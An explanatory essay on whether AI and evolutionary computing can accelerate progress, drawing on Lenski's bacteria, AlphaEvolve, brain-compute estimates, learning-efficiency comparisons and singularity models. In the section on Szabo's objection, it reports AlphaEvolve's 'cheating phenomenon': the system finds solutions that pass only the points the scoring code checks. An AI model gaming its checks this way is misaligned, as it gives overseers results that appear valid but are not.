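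A few rare generations matter far more than the rest. The flasks had always contained citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations started to eat it. Lenski's team went back to the frozen samples and found that only bacteria from after about generation 20,000 were likely to evolve the ability again. Earlier mutations, whether or not they were useful at the time, had made the ability more likely to evolve.

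Lenski has also studied evolution in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. In a study published in 2003, he and three colleagues gave programs extra time for performing logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 runs. When they rewarded only that operation, it did not evolve in any of 50 runs. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations in both cases, so the difference came from rewarding the simpler operations along the way.

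### When a language model proposes the changes

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, so most trials are wasted. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces random mutation with a large language model. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a working program and code that scores it. AlphaEvolve gives the model several earlier programs with their scores, and the model generates an edit. The system runs the edited program, scores it and stores it in a database, from which it picks programs to edit later.

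Better suggestions greatly reduce the number of trials. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller language models, used millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969. It found the new method by rewriting an ordinary search program through 15 mutations.

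The language model in AlphaEvolve had already learned from an enormous amount of code and mathematics written by people. Comparing AlphaEvolve's fifteen mutations with 31,000 generations of bacteria leaves out the time those people spent.

Each cycle also has to wait for the language model, which is often much slower than checking a candidate answer to a mathematical problem. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, got round this by evolving programs that search for an answer, instead of the answer itself. They gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, in which it could test millions of possibilities. The raw speed of electronics clearly helps here, because each slow call to the model leads to a great deal of fast computing.

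Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most and beat it on several. Many of the improvements in this kind of work are small. In 11 dimensions, for example, mathematicians knew how to make 592 equal spheres touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The researchers think it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had found time to try, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

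Later results fit this description. In March 2026, Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reported that AlphaEvolve had raised the lower limits on five Ramsey numbers by one each. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include either a group of a given size who all know one another or a group of a given size who are all strangers. In August, Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) described an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that had rewritten its own solver. The agent fitted 27 circles into a square, and their radii added up to 0.023 per cent more than a record from 2011. This is the company's own account, but anyone can check the coordinates.

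*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so these methods don't depend on one company's technology.

#### Speed, cost and human help

Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, an experiment can create up to 100,000 programs, work on 30 at once and run for seven days. Reaching 100,000 in a week requires about ten programs a minute, so with 30 running at once, each must be written and tested in about three minutes on average. One of Lenski's flasks produces about 14 times as many new mutants a day, so AlphaEvolve's advantage comes from the quality of its variants rather than their number.

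On one simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record for a few dollars in language model fees. They used a small model that needed about twice as many calls as a larger one but cost much less per call. On a harder problem, the small model couldn't find the best constructions. They also compared runs with 2 and 20 parallel threads. The runs with 20 threads beat the record much sooner but cost more because they used more calls in total.

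People still do important parts of the work. In Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in that problem was using it. In one case, they asked it for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. It did poorly until they told it that smaller sets were possible, and then it improved immediately, even though they hadn't said how to build them.

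Working out what to ask for also takes longer than setting up a run. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a programmer likewise provides the instructions, the first version of the code and the scoring method before the loop can start.

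The most useful measurement of the speedup comes from Google's engineering and is based on the time needed to get a useful result. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve code that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's language model. The new code ran 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that would have taken engineers several months. If "days" means four days and "several months" means four months, the speedup is about thirtyfold, though this compares AlphaEvolve with engineers rather than with natural selection.

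### Szabo's objection

In 2011 the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, argued that they can learn about the real world only what their simulations represent, and that most simulations leave out so much that the results are useless. His example was John Koza, a pioneer of evolving programs, who by Szabo's count had found about 20 useful inventions in about 20 years. Most of them involved electronic circuits, which are unusually easy to simulate. Szabo therefore expected evolutionary methods to bring steady improvements where simulations are good, slow ones elsewhere, and no runaway growth.

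Simulated evolution has often gone wrong in this way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' stories, describes a simulator that saved computing time by using coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with very few cells. Between steps, their undersides sank into the ground. The simulator then pushed them out, which gave them free energy to move, so they scored well by doing something no real animal could do.

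AlphaEvolve has similar problems. Suppose a mathematical function has to be positive everywhere, but the scoring code checks it only at certain points. The system may find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and found that it could also happen when cheap language models did some of the checking.

Szabo's point undermines the multi-millionfold claim because accurate simulations take longer to run. The simulator with the tiny creatures was flawed because its designers wanted it to run faster. In the 2000s, an accurate simulation of the air around a flapping wing could take hours for a single time step, so the Chalmers robot was probably much quicker than a faithful simulation of itself.

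One way around the problem is to evolve the design on a real machine. *Evolving Vision-based Flying Robots* (2002) reports that circuits evolved on a small airship, without human intervention, could fly it around a room using a camera. Gas kept the airship up, so the circuits only had to steer. Each trial took as long as the flight itself, so this method gives up the speed advantage.

Szabo's critics can point to designs that evolved in simulation and then worked outside it:

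- In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved simple crawling robots in a computer and then made them from plastic. Science News' *Robots making robots, with some help* shows one creeping across sand.
- In 2006, NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that had evolved in simulation.
- Researchers at Delft used a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, to teach a flapping robot called DelFly to find and fly through an open window. According to Robohub's *Evolutionary Approaches for Flying Robots with Guido De Croon* (2016), they chose a form of controller that people could read, so that they could correct it by hand where the simulation differed from reality.
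- AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues evolved it in a simulator based on past workloads and tested it on recent ones it had not seen. After Google adopted the rule everywhere, measurements confirmed that it was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

These successes show that Szabo was too pessimistic if he meant that simulated evolution rarely produces anything useful. But they don't refute his main argument, because antennas and job queues are relatively easy to simulate accurately, and DelFly needed manual corrections. Novikov and colleagues accept a similar limit when they write that tasks which need manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

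His argument is weakest for software. A program that sorts numbers quickly in a test will also sort them quickly in use, because the test and the real task are the same. Szabo thought that using evolution to improve evolutionary programs was useless, since nobody can tell how well a new version will search without running it. But AlphaEvolve runs each of its search programs for a few minutes, and this has been enough to find better ones. Machine evolution can therefore be fast in software, the field that matters most for improving AI. It cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, and halving that time would take about 70 such improvements in a row.

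### How much computing would it take to repeat evolution?

Smart suggests that computers might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in as little as 50 years, but leaves open how much computing that would take.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a well-known estimate in 2020. She assumed that an average of 10<sup>21</sup> animals had been alive at any time since the first nervous systems, most of them tiny creatures like nematode worms, and that each one's nervous system did the equivalent of 10<sup>4</sup> computer operations a second. A billion years is roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, so:

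10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>41</sup> operations

On these assumptions, all the nervous systems on Earth perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. A data centre with a million AI chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, performs 10<sup>21</sup>, so its simulated evolution would run ten thousand times slower than natural evolution. Running ten million times faster than nature, as Smart proposed, would require 100 billion of these data centres.

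Other reasonable assumptions give very different totals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumed about 10<sup>25</sup> nerve cells in all the world's animals and listed several ways to simulate each one. The table shows his figures multiplied by a billion years.

| What the computer simulates | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems, on Cotra's assumptions | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Very simple nerve cells (1,000 operations a second each) | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
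| Electrically realistic nerve cells (1.2 million a second each) | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Nerve cells with many separate parts (up to 12 billion a second each) | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

The highest figure is 40 billion times the lowest, mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs. A simple model might be enough if learning depends only on which cells fire and when, but it would evolve the wrong thing if learning depends on chemistry inside each branch of a cell. None of these figures includes the animals' bodies or surroundings, yet if Szabo's objection is right, a poor simulation of the surroundings would ruin the result.

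The computation needed could also be far lower. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as digestion and resistance to disease, and animals often took years to grow up and breed. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, leave out the diseases and simulate much shorter lives. Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggested in a 2012 paper that such changes could greatly reduce the computation, but no one can say by how much without knowing which parts of evolution were necessary.

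They also discussed luck, which could increase the computation needed without any obvious limit. Cotra's figure covers one attempt, on a planet where it succeeded. If intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, nearly every attempt to repeat it would fail, and the expected computation would rise from 10<sup>41</sup> operations to 10<sup>53</sup>. Our existence doesn't rule out odds that low, because of the same selection bias that weakens Smart's embryo analogy.

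AlphaEvolve avoids almost all of this work by starting with a language model that has learned from the writing of people, whose brains evolution has already produced. How fast such a system improves then depends largely on how well its neural network learns.

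## Do faster circuits learn faster than brains?

Neural networks, living or artificial, learn by adjusting the connections between their units. Three factors determine how fast they improve:

learning rate = trials per second × trials run in parallel × competence gained per trial

A trial is one experience a learner can learn from, such as reading a word or playing a rally in a game. The competence gained per trial is the learner's *sample efficiency*. The formula gives only a rough average, because beginners gain more from each trial than experts do, and learners working in parallel often learn the same things.

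Faster switching directly raises only the first factor, and the brain offsets much of that gain by performing vast numbers of operations at once.

### How much does a brain do at once?

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which pass signals to one another across synapses. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 180 to 320 trillion synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 firings a second, and concludes that between 18 and 640 trillion signals cross synapses every second.

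A processor that ticks two billion times a second and handles one signal per tick would handle 9,000 to 320,000 times fewer signals than the brain. The brain's parallelism therefore more than cancels the processor's ten-millionfold lead in switching speed. Engineers have made chips parallel too, and a modern AI chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. If one operation can stand in for one signal, that is 2 to 60 times as many as the brain handles.

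That assumption is uncertain because AI Impacts counted only communication between neurons, and computation inside them is much harder to estimate. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers had argued in 2015 that it would take at least 10<sup>21</sup>. The highest figure is 100 million times the lowest, so this uncertainty is larger than the speedup Smart claims.

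### Dettmers's case for a more powerful brain

Dettmers argued that much of a neuron's computation happens in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, before the cell adds those signals up. Simple models leave this out and assume that a neuron only sums its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. A dendrite can produce a small electrical spike of its own, which amplifies signals on neighbouring branches. He compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network, the kind of artificial network that then dominated image recognition.

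He called his estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second a lower bound because it left out most of the chemistry inside the cell. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 0.58 × 10<sup>15</sup> on a test that resembles practical work, so computers needed about 21 doublings to reach his estimate. Depending on the doubling time, they would reach it in 2037, 2053 or 2078. He thought the latest date was the most realistic and considered a singularity this century unlikely.

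Later research supports his view of the neuron. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the firing of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron.

The figure of 10<sup>21</sup> is more doubtful. One reader of the post pointed out that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second at body temperature. An ordinary computer erases dozens of bits in each operation of the kind Dettmers counted, so a brain that worked the same way would exceed the limit. His figure makes more sense as an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain in detail, which may be far more than is needed to do what a brain does. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would take far more computation than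 doing its sums.

His hardware forecast has done fairly well. In 2025 the El Capitan supercomputer reached about 17 × 10<sup>15</sup> on the same test, which implies a doubling every two years and puts 10<sup>21</sup> in the late 2050s. But he also thought it "rather arrogant" to suppose that better algorithms could manage with less computing power than the brain. Language models have since learned to converse and write software on hardware far below his figure of 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, so a machine clearly doesn't need that much computing power to learn a great deal. They have not matched everything a brain does, and he could still be right that doing so requires it.

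Dettmers now builds AI systems that write software, as he describes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026). He is still a sceptic, for a different reason. In an essay of December 2025, Dettmers argued that the main limit on computing is moving data. A larger memory has to sit further from the circuits that use it, which makes it slower, and extra arithmetic is useless if the data can't arrive in time. He expects little further improvement from AI chips. Whether or not he is right about that, the argument shows why switching speed overstates how fast a chip can work. (An AI model produced more than 95 per cent of the essay's text, he later disclosed, mostly from his dictation.)

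### A child and a language model

Both a person and a machine can learn to read an unfamiliar short story and answer questions about it as well as an average 13-year-old. AI companies now publish little about how they train their best models, so this example uses Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta released in 2024 with unusually detailed training figures.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At two tokens per word, that is 7.8 trillion words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Training took 30.8 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 chips, equivalent to running all of them continuously for about 78 days.

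*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) puts human conversation at 100 to 300 words a minute and the output of the median language model on widely available hardware at 30 tokens a second, or 900 words a minute.

| | Person | Language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of output | 100–300 words a minute | 900 words a minute | model 3 to 9 times faster |
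| Words needed | 100 million | 7.8 trillion | model needs 78,000 times more |
| Calendar time | 13 years | 78 days | model 61 times faster |

Olin-Ammentorp also compares output in bits and gets a larger ratio of twenty to one, with 200 bits a second for the model and 10 for people. But he counts 12 bits per word for the model, and by that standard ordinary speech would carry 20 to 60 bits a second. In 2025 the chip company Cerebras reported that another Meta model produced more than 2,500 tokens a second on its specialised hardware, which is 250 to 750 times the speed of speech.

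None of these output speeds explains the 78 days, because a model in training mostly reads. Llama 3.1 got through 100 billion words a day, while the child heard about 21,000, so the model took in words 4.7 million times faster. This is about half of Smart's ten million, though the closeness is a coincidence. Meta could have doubled the figure by buying twice as many chips. Compared with the child, the three factors are:

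290 (words per second on each chip) × 16,384 (chips) ÷ 78,000 (extra words needed) ≈ 61

Poor sample efficiency therefore used up nearly all of a multi-millionfold lead, and what remained was a speedup of about sixty.

The figure of sixty is rough. The model probably reached a 13-year-old's standard before its training ended, and it also learned several languages and a great deal of programming. But the child also learned to walk, swim and make friends, and didn't need a team of engineers or a library of text prepared in advance.

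The child also had much more than words to learn from. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that people act on only about one part in 100 million of what their senses take in, which implies that the senses take in roughly a billion bits a second. Over 13 years of waking life, that is several hundred times as much data as the model's text contained. Counting all this data makes the child the less efficient learner, but the word count is probably the better guide to learning language, because most of what the senses take in is repetitive and blind children learn to talk without any visual information.

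Machines can narrow the gap. The winning BabyLM model in 2023 was trained on 100 million words, repeated many times. It scored higher on the organisers' tests, which focused on grammar and basic comprehension, than models trained on trillions of words. In 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford reached the same performance with about a fifth of the usual text by making repeated passes through it and combining several models. These methods use more computing to learn more from each word. Fast hardware can therefore improve sample efficiency indirectly, which gives Smart's argument some support, although a factor of five is small compared with 78,000.

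### Living neurons against algorithms at Pong

A child and a language model learn in very different circumstances. DishBrain, a system that connects a layer of living neurons to a simulation of the video game Pong, allows a tidier comparison. Brett Kagan and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied* and reported apparent learning within five minutes of play.

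The neurons grow on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight points on the chip stimulate the cells. The point used indicates the ball's height, and the pulse frequency indicates its distance. Electrical activity in other regions moves the paddle up or down. The cells receive a brief, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hits the ball, and four seconds of random stimulation followed by a four-second pause when it misses. The system is based on the theory that networks of neurons reorganise in ways that make their input more predictable, as hitting the ball does.

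*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared human and mouse neural cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that sells computers containing living neurons, did the work with university researchers and has a commercial interest in the result.

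The researchers gave each algorithm 70 rallies to match the roughly 69 that a culture played in a 20-minute session. They also tried three kinds of input, ranging from a full image of 1,600 pixels to simple coordinates much like the signals the neurons received. They ran each algorithm 150 times and tested various settings.

The cultures averaged the most hits per rally with every kind of input. They also improved significantly between the first 5 minutes and the last 15, while the algorithms mostly did not. Some algorithms did better than the human cells at the start. When the algorithms continued for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures.

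This is good evidence that living neurons can learn something useful from very few trials, but weaker evidence that biology has a fundamental advantage. The three algorithms date from the 2010s, and researchers have long known that they need a lot of practice. In 2021 a newer method called EfficientZero matched typical human scores across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. Khajehnejad and colleagues accept that more efficient algorithms exist and suggest testing them. The cultures may also have had a head start. The 24 cultures played more than 250 sessions in total, so most sessions were not a culture's first, while each run of an algorithm began from scratch. The standard of play was low, and the researchers counted three hits in a row as a long rally.

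Comparing learners after the same number of rallies also removes the machine's main advantage, its speed of play. Suppose an algorithm needs 30,000 rallies to catch up. At the cultures' pace of 3.5 a minute, this would take six days. A simulated game that ran a thousand times faster would finish in under nine minutes, less than half the length of one session for the neurons. The algorithm is a far less efficient learner but could still learn in less time, as long as it can practise in simulation rather than with a real ball.

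### Circuits that imitate neurons

Smart's defenders can argue that electronics will one day copy the brain's learning method and run it at electronic speed. Two kinds of machine already run networks of brain-like neurons, and their speeds give some idea of how much of electronics' raw speed advantage remains in such networks.

One approach is to calculate the activity of each neuron. In 2022, engineers at the Jülich research centre in Germany simulated 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, about a cubic millimetre of cortex, four times faster than real time. Helmholtz's *Faster than the Biological Model* describes this as a record. The network did not learn anything. It was roughly a millionth the size of a human brain, and its neuron model was more than 120 years old and left out the dendrites.

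Larger networks run more slowly. According to Helmholtz, a conventional supercomputer simulates a few million neurons 30 times slower than real time. Arithmetic takes time, and so does moving data between memory and processors, which are usually separate. Neurons also exchange enormous numbers of very short messages, whereas computer networks work best with long ones. In 2025 researchers from the United States and Japan used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate about nine million neurons of a mouse's cortex, this time with branching dendrites. Each second of activity took about 30 seconds to compute.

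The other approach is to build neurons directly as circuits. In Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS system, the charge on a tiny capacitor represents the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Capacitors this small charge and discharge so quickly that the network runs about a thousand times faster than biology. In 2019 Timo Wunderlich and colleagues trained an early version of the current chip to play a simplified game of Pong at this speed. The connections between neurons changed according to the timing of the neurons' signals and the reward that followed. Biologists think the brain uses a similar rule.

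This is probably the closest anyone has come to demonstrating an intrinsic speedup in learning. A brain-like network learned by a brain-like method, and the physics of its circuits made it a thousand times faster. But Smart's figure is ten thousand times larger than that. The current chip has 512 neurons, and a human brain has about 170 million times as many. Connecting enough chips to make up the difference would bring back the delays that slow the supercomputers. The chip also simulated the game, so the ball moved at electronic speed too.

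### Skills that machines can copy

Machines can also share what they learn by copying it, an advantage that has little to do with switching speed. When a person learns a skill, the knowledge ends up in the connections of one brain, and nobody can extract it. Anyone else who wants the skill has to learn it again. An artificial network stores what it has learned as a list of numbers, which a computer can copy exactly.

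Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send them to another data centre in 11 minutes, and the new copy can then do everything the original can. Thirteen years of growing up takes about 600,000 times as long. This ability to copy what has been learned is the strongest argument for speedups on Smart's scale, and it would hold even if electronics switched no faster than neurons.

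A million new accountants can all study at the same time, so training them takes only as long as training one. Copying a trained model saves that one period of study, plus the cost of teaching a million people and of the time they spend as students. It saves far more when knowledge keeps changing, because a million accountants have to learn the new tax rules after every revision, while a company can update one model and copy it.

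Copies can also learn together. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2023 that this gives digital systems a decisive advantage over brains. Ten thousand copies can each study something different and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy gains from what the others learned. People have to share knowledge through language, which carries far less information than a full set of connections. Brains cannot simply grow to compensate, either. In his 2025 essay, Dettmers argues that pregnant women could not supply enough energy for babies with larger brains, whereas a data centre can keep expanding as long as it has enough power.

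Companies already use this kind of sharing during training. Groups of chips hold identical copies of a model and process different pieces of text. Each group calculates how the connections should change, and the system averages these changes and applies the average to every copy. This method let Meta train one model on 16,384 chips.

Parallel learning has diminishing returns, because many examples teach much the same lesson. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found a useful approximation for the number of adjustments a model needs, where *b* is the number of examples averaged in each adjustment and *c* depends on the task:

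adjustments needed = minimum × (1 + *c*/*b*)

If *b* equals *c*, training takes twice the minimum number of adjustments. Using ten times as many chips to increase *b* tenfold reduces this to 1.1 times the minimum. That would cut the training time by only 45 per cent, and the model would have to process 5.5 times as many examples in total. *c* tends to rise as a model improves, so large models can make good use of more chips than small ones can. But no number of chips will bring the adjustments below the minimum, and the speed of each chip still matters because the adjustments have to happen one after another.

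### Learning after training

The connections in most language models stop changing when training ends. A model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but that information is usually stored only as text that the model processes again. People learn all the time. Olin-Ammentorp notes that human learning happens over seconds, during overnight sleep, and over days to months of practice, while a language model needs further training to learn something permanently.

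Olin-Ammentorp estimates that further training, or *fine-tuning*, requires 0.1 to 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training. For Llama 3.1 on the same chips, fine-tuning would take between 2 and 19 hours. However, a model tends to lose some of its general knowledge as it specialises.

A model that already knows a lot can learn from surprisingly few examples. In 2025 Dettmers and his intern Ethan Shen tried to make a small model better at navigating large programs. They showed it summaries of individual functions and trained it to find the right one. Dettmers reports that after 500 examples it could search almost as well as the best models available. Learning to edit the code took many more examples because editing requires more precision. This complicates the comparison with children, because training on 7.8 trillion words partly serves to reduce the number of examples a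 model needs later. An adult who picks up a card game in ten minutes is also drawing on years of earlier experience.

Their later method adapts a medium-sized model to an organisation's code. A larger model searches the code for bugs that may not exist, and the smaller one learns from records of the search. Dettmers says this takes a couple of days on a single chip, and that the smaller model can then equal or beat the larger one on that code. If a new programmer would need two months to know the code equally well, the speedup is about thirtyfold, similar to the sixtyfold figure for reading. But the smaller model was mainly acquiring knowledge that the larger one already had.

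Other researchers are trying to make models teach themselves. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes about a passage and then fine-tune itself on them. When tested without the passage, it answered 47 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

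Forgetting also limits what copies can share once they are in use. A thousand copies working for a thousand firms might each learn something valuable, but combining the changes could damage skills they all started with. The firms might also refuse to share what their copies have learned with competitors.

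## Would a constant speedup produce a singularity?

Most of the speedups that hold up in practice so far are between thirtyfold and a thousandfold. If Smart's figure is right and machines make progress ten million times faster than people do, new advances would arrive much sooner, but the speedup alone wouldn't make growth infinite. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on how much each advance helps to produce the next.

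### The same curve on a faster clock

A simple equation can describe a technology that helps to improve itself:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*<sup>*p*</sup>

*I* is capability, such as the performance of the best AI system, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast it grows. The constant *c* sets the pace, so a fixed speedup multiplies *c*. The exponent *p* shows how much existing capability helps to create more:

- If *p* is 0, existing capability doesn't help, and *I* rises by the same amount every year.
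- If *p* is between 0 and 1, each year's gain is larger than the last, but the percentage growth rate falls.
- If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of growth, so growth is exponential.
- If *p* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of growth, and *I* reaches infinity at a finite date.

Multiplying *c* by ten million produces ten million years of progress in one year, whatever the value of *p*. In the table, capability starts at 1 and *c* is 0.01 a year.

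| *p* | Time to grow a millionfold | Time with *c* ten million times larger | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 200,000 years | 7 days | no |
| 1 | 1,400 years | 73 minutes | no |
| 2 | just under 100 years | about 5 minutes | yes |

For *p* above 1, the date of the infinity comes from adding up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of d*I* takes d*I* divided by the speed of growth. Adding these times from the starting capability, *I*<sub>0</sub>, all the way to infinity gives the total time *T*:

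*T* = ∫ d*I*/(*cI*<sup>*p*</sup>) = 1 / [*c* × (*p* − 1) × *I*<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*−1</sup>]

With *p* = 2 and the table's other values, *T* is 100 years. Because *c* is in the denominator, making it ten million times larger reduces *T* by the same factor, to about five minutes. When *p* is 1 or less, the sum of the times is infinite whatever the value of *c*.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* reaches the same conclusion without the equation. It describes a graph of progress in a purely human future and claims that adding AI would give "exactly the same line" with different dates along the bottom. This is correct if AI only speeds up research by a constant factor, but wrong if AI also changes *p*.

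### Felten's objection

The computer scientist Edward Felten thinks the word "singularity" is a mistake. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he accepts that computers have improved remarkably fast, but points out that exponential growth never reaches infinity. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and he argues that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

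The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. World population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and eventually 1 per cent, so its growth was faster than exponential for a very long time. Christiano accepted that growth rates can't rise for ever, but he thought it more useful to ask whether they could still reach 10 or 100 per cent a year, because most people would call a large enough rise a singularity.

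Felten's point about exponential growth is correct, but it does little to weaken Smart's argument, which depends on change becoming too fast for people to follow, not infinitely fast. The world economy doubles about every 15 years. If it grew ten million times faster, it would double every 47 seconds, and people couldn't keep up even though the growth was still only exponential.

A multiplier as large as Smart's is hard to justify for the whole economy. The economist Robin Hanson looked for sudden jumps in the growth of human output and, according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, found that farming raised the growth rate about 250-fold and the Industrial Revolution about 60-fold. Another jump of this size would cut the economy's doubling time to weeks or months. The essay itself predicts a 15-fold jump, with the economy doubling every year. Smart's multiplier is 40,000 times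 larger than the jump Hanson found for farming.

### When each step is harder than the last

Progress can also get harder as it goes on. Suppose the first improvement to a machine takes a year of work, and each later one takes twice as much work as the one before. The first *n* improvements then take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 years in total. A century is long enough for six improvements, which take 63 years, but not for a seventh.

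A ten-millionfold speedup fits a billion years of work into the same century. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, that is enough for 29 improvements, only 23 more than before, because ten million is about 2<sup>23</sup>. If each took just 10 per cent more work than the last, the speedup would add nearly 170 improvements.

The value of 23 improvements depends on what each one does. Doubling a chip's speed 23 times makes it about eight million times faster, but raising a weather forecast's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point 23 times adds only 2.3 points, which few people will notice.

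Some progress also has a ceiling, which a speedup can't raise. The imaginary chip-designing program with ever-shrinking gains would get there ten million times sooner, but it would still end up only about a fifth better than it started.

### How a speedup can feed on itself

A speedup reinforces itself when it helps produce further speedups, and *c* is then no longer constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, and the computers' speed reaches infinity four years after the start.

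With a fixed ten-millionfold speedup and no feedback, computers would double in speed every six seconds. Growth would at first be far faster than in Solomonoff's example, but it would never reach infinity because each doubling would still take six seconds.

Human history may include a case of such feedback. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which larger populations have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. In this model, technology grows exponentially if the population is fixed. When population grows along with technology, *p* rises above 1, which would explain the hyperbolic phase of population growth.

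Ord adds that each trip round the feedback loop takes time, because an AI system has to design, build and test its successor. If this *generation time* can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each generation gains. For capability to reach infinity, the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely in practice.

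Ord therefore expects any explosive growth to be faster than exponential for a while but finite at every date. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would seem to be heading for infinity but would never reach it if the pattern continued. Ord notes that Kurzweil also preferred a model without an infinity because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

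The minimum generation time matters less for the ordinary meaning of a singularity. If Solomonoff's doublings got no shorter than a day, growth would speed up for about four years and then stay at one doubling a day. Growth would then be exponential, but it would still multiply capability a billionfold every month.

### Chalmers: do smarter designers make smarter designs?

Solomonoff's researchers get faster but not cleverer. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this a speed explosion and distinguished it from the intelligence explosion Good described. He thought either could happen without the other, though they would work especially well together.

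Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion has three steps. First, people will eventually create AI as intelligent as themselves. Second, they or their machines will improve the same methods to create AI more intelligent than people. Third, each machine will design a more intelligent successor, as in Good's loop. Chalmers allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the process.

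The last step relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. According to this thesis, within some class of systems, a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose a machine with a score of 100 can design one with a score of 110. If the thesis is true, the second machine can design one with a score of 120, the third one with a score of 130, and so on without limit. If each extra 10 points in the designer added only 5 to the design, the scores would be 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and would never reach 120. Faster machines would reach the same scores sooner.

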